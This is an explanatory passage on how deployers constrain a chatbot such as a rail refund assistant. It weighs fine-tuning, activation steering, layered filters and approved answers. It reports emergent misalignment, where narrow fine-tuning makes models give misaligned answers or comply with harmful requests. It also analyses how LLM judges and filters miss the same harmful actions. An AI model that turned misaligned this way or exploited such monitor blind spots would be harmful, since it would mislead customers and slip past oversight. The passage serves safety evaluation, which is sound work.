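Training can have larger side effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security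 course, so the code alone can't be the cause. The 2026 experiments support one explanation, that training strengthens a bad character already present in the model. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a small set of directions in the model's internal state, and removing these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

Researchers have since found the effect across model families and sizes, although *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes its cause as still contested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varies across questions. A short test could therefore miss it. The damage may also be hard to reverse. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless examples only partly repaired a model that handles images and text.

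Training a model on good refund answers is much more innocent than training it to write insecure code, but a rail company that does so should still check for harmful side effects. Even a little extra training on school mathematics made Maini and colleagues' models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Old support transcripts may also contain wrong answers, and training on incorrect advice is also known to cause emergent misalignment. The company would have to repeat its tests for dangerous and abusive replies after every round of tuning.

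Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity as it writes. The deployer can adjust its strength, but needs access to the model's weights or at least its activations. When Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small models, no steering method beat prompting without more side effects. Such side effects are widespread. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours and found that strengthening one could amplify a second, even though strengthening the second suppressed the first. It also presents a method that can forecast many of these effects before anyone applies the steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one method of steering for honesty lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on a test of general knowledge by 16 points, though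 steering for compassion did little harm. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering left knowledge nearly intact but weakened safeguards. A deployer who checks for such damage may still miss some, since *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found losses in abilities outside the set that its tests protected. For now, a deployer with a working prompt has little reason to add steering.

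### What a second layer adds

Most products combine methods, and the benefit depends on whether the methods fail on the same inputs. If the prompt fails in a share $a$ of replies, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those failures, then a share $a\times m$ of all replies are bad and reach customers. With $a=2\%$ and $m=10\%$, this is 0.2%, or four of the refund assistant's 2,000 daily replies. But $m$ has to be measured on the replies where the prompt failed. If the same unusual messages confuse both the model and the filter, $m$ might be 60%, and 1.2% of replies, or 24 a day, would get through.

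The medical test by Li, Sun and colleagues shows that a filter can miss a larger share of the harmful queries a model answers unsafely than of harmful queries overall. OpenAI's filter missed 54% of all harmful queries but, by their figures, about 89% of the ones that Qwen2.5 7B answered unsafely. For OpenBioLLM 8B, which answered most harmful queries, it missed 55%, about the same as overall.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agents' actions miss the same ones, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text patterns missed 13.4% by itself. Combined with one of those judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

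Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

$$n=\frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share that every layer missed and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges come to 1.3 layers, and the patterns with one judge to 2.1. Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same one.

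Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combination. Adding more patterns cut the pattern layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a person as misses), but the new patterns caught nothing that any team of three judges had let through. A layer that fails independently of the others can also still miss many actions. The patterns missed 53% of one group of actions they weren't written for. Any connection between the failures of patterns and judges was too weak to detect, which doesn't prove that they fail independently. Nobody in the test was adapting their behaviour to get past the checks.

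*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment, done long before language models, in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. This was apparently because programmers with similar training find the same things hard. Language models share much more of their training than people do, so they may be even more likely to fail together.

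Shared failures also limit how much extra filters can help. Suppose 1% of bad replies would get past any filter based on a language model, and each filter independently misses 10% of the rest. Three filters together miss 1.1%, and a fourth lowers this only to 1.01%. *SAGE* (2026) proves a version of this result and recommends layers that differ in vendor, training data and kind of input. For the refund assistant, Yang's results suggest that a program comparing dates with the policy would add more protection than a second language model checking the same draft.

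### The refund assistant, rebuilt

The rail company could rebuild its assistant so that a program decides every payment and calculates every deadline and amount from the records. The assistant could then either write its own sentences around those figures or select approved answers with blanks for the program to fill in.

| Rule | Model writes the reply | Model selects an approved answer |
|---|---|---|
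| Discuss only rail travel | Rests on the model and filters | Guaranteed |
| Quote only the published refund policy | Guaranteed for figures that the program inserts, not for the words around them | Guaranteed wording, but the model may pick the wrong passage |
| Promise no money | No payment outside the policy, but the model can still promise one | Guaranteed |
| Stay polite | Rests on the model and filters | No rude wording, but the answer may be tactless |
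| Hand complaints to staff | Rests on the model | Rests on the model |

"Guaranteed" assumes that the staff who wrote the answers and the program made no mistakes, and that somebody updates both when the policy changes.

With approved answers, the company can guarantee full compliance with two of its five rules and the wording required by two more. The false deadline of 60 days can no longer appear unless an employee types it. The rest depends on understanding the customer. A passenger who missed a funeral might get a cheerful paragraph about claim forms, which would be a bad reply even though it contains no rude words. The rule on complaints is the hardest to enforce because the model has to recognise a complaint. The company can put a link to staff under every answer, but that only gives customers the option of contacting them.

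### Reasons to stay with a prompt and a filter

The approved-answer version is also a much less capable assistant. Passengers ask about split tickets, folding bicycles and connections with other companies' trains, and some ask in Polish. A general model with the policy in its prompt can attempt all of these questions, while an assistant limited to 80 English answers would have to refer most of them to staff. A library of approved answers can't work for a tutor or a writing tool, which has to produce new text.

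Using a prompt is also cheaper and faster. If customers start asking about a strike, the company can add a sentence to the prompt the same morning. With a library, someone has to write, check and perhaps translate a new answer. The best models follow their prompts in about 98% of deliberate conflicts, so preventing the remaining failures may not justify that work if each one costs a few pounds.

That argument is weakest for payments. A program can check a payment in a fraction of a second, and Yu and colleagues spent about a dollar on having a leading model turn an airline's policy into rules, though a person should still read the rules. The rail company could therefore use code to check payments from the first day and use only the prompt and the filter for conversation. After a few months, it could find the most common passenger questions in its records and write approved answers for those,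 while the model still handles the rest.
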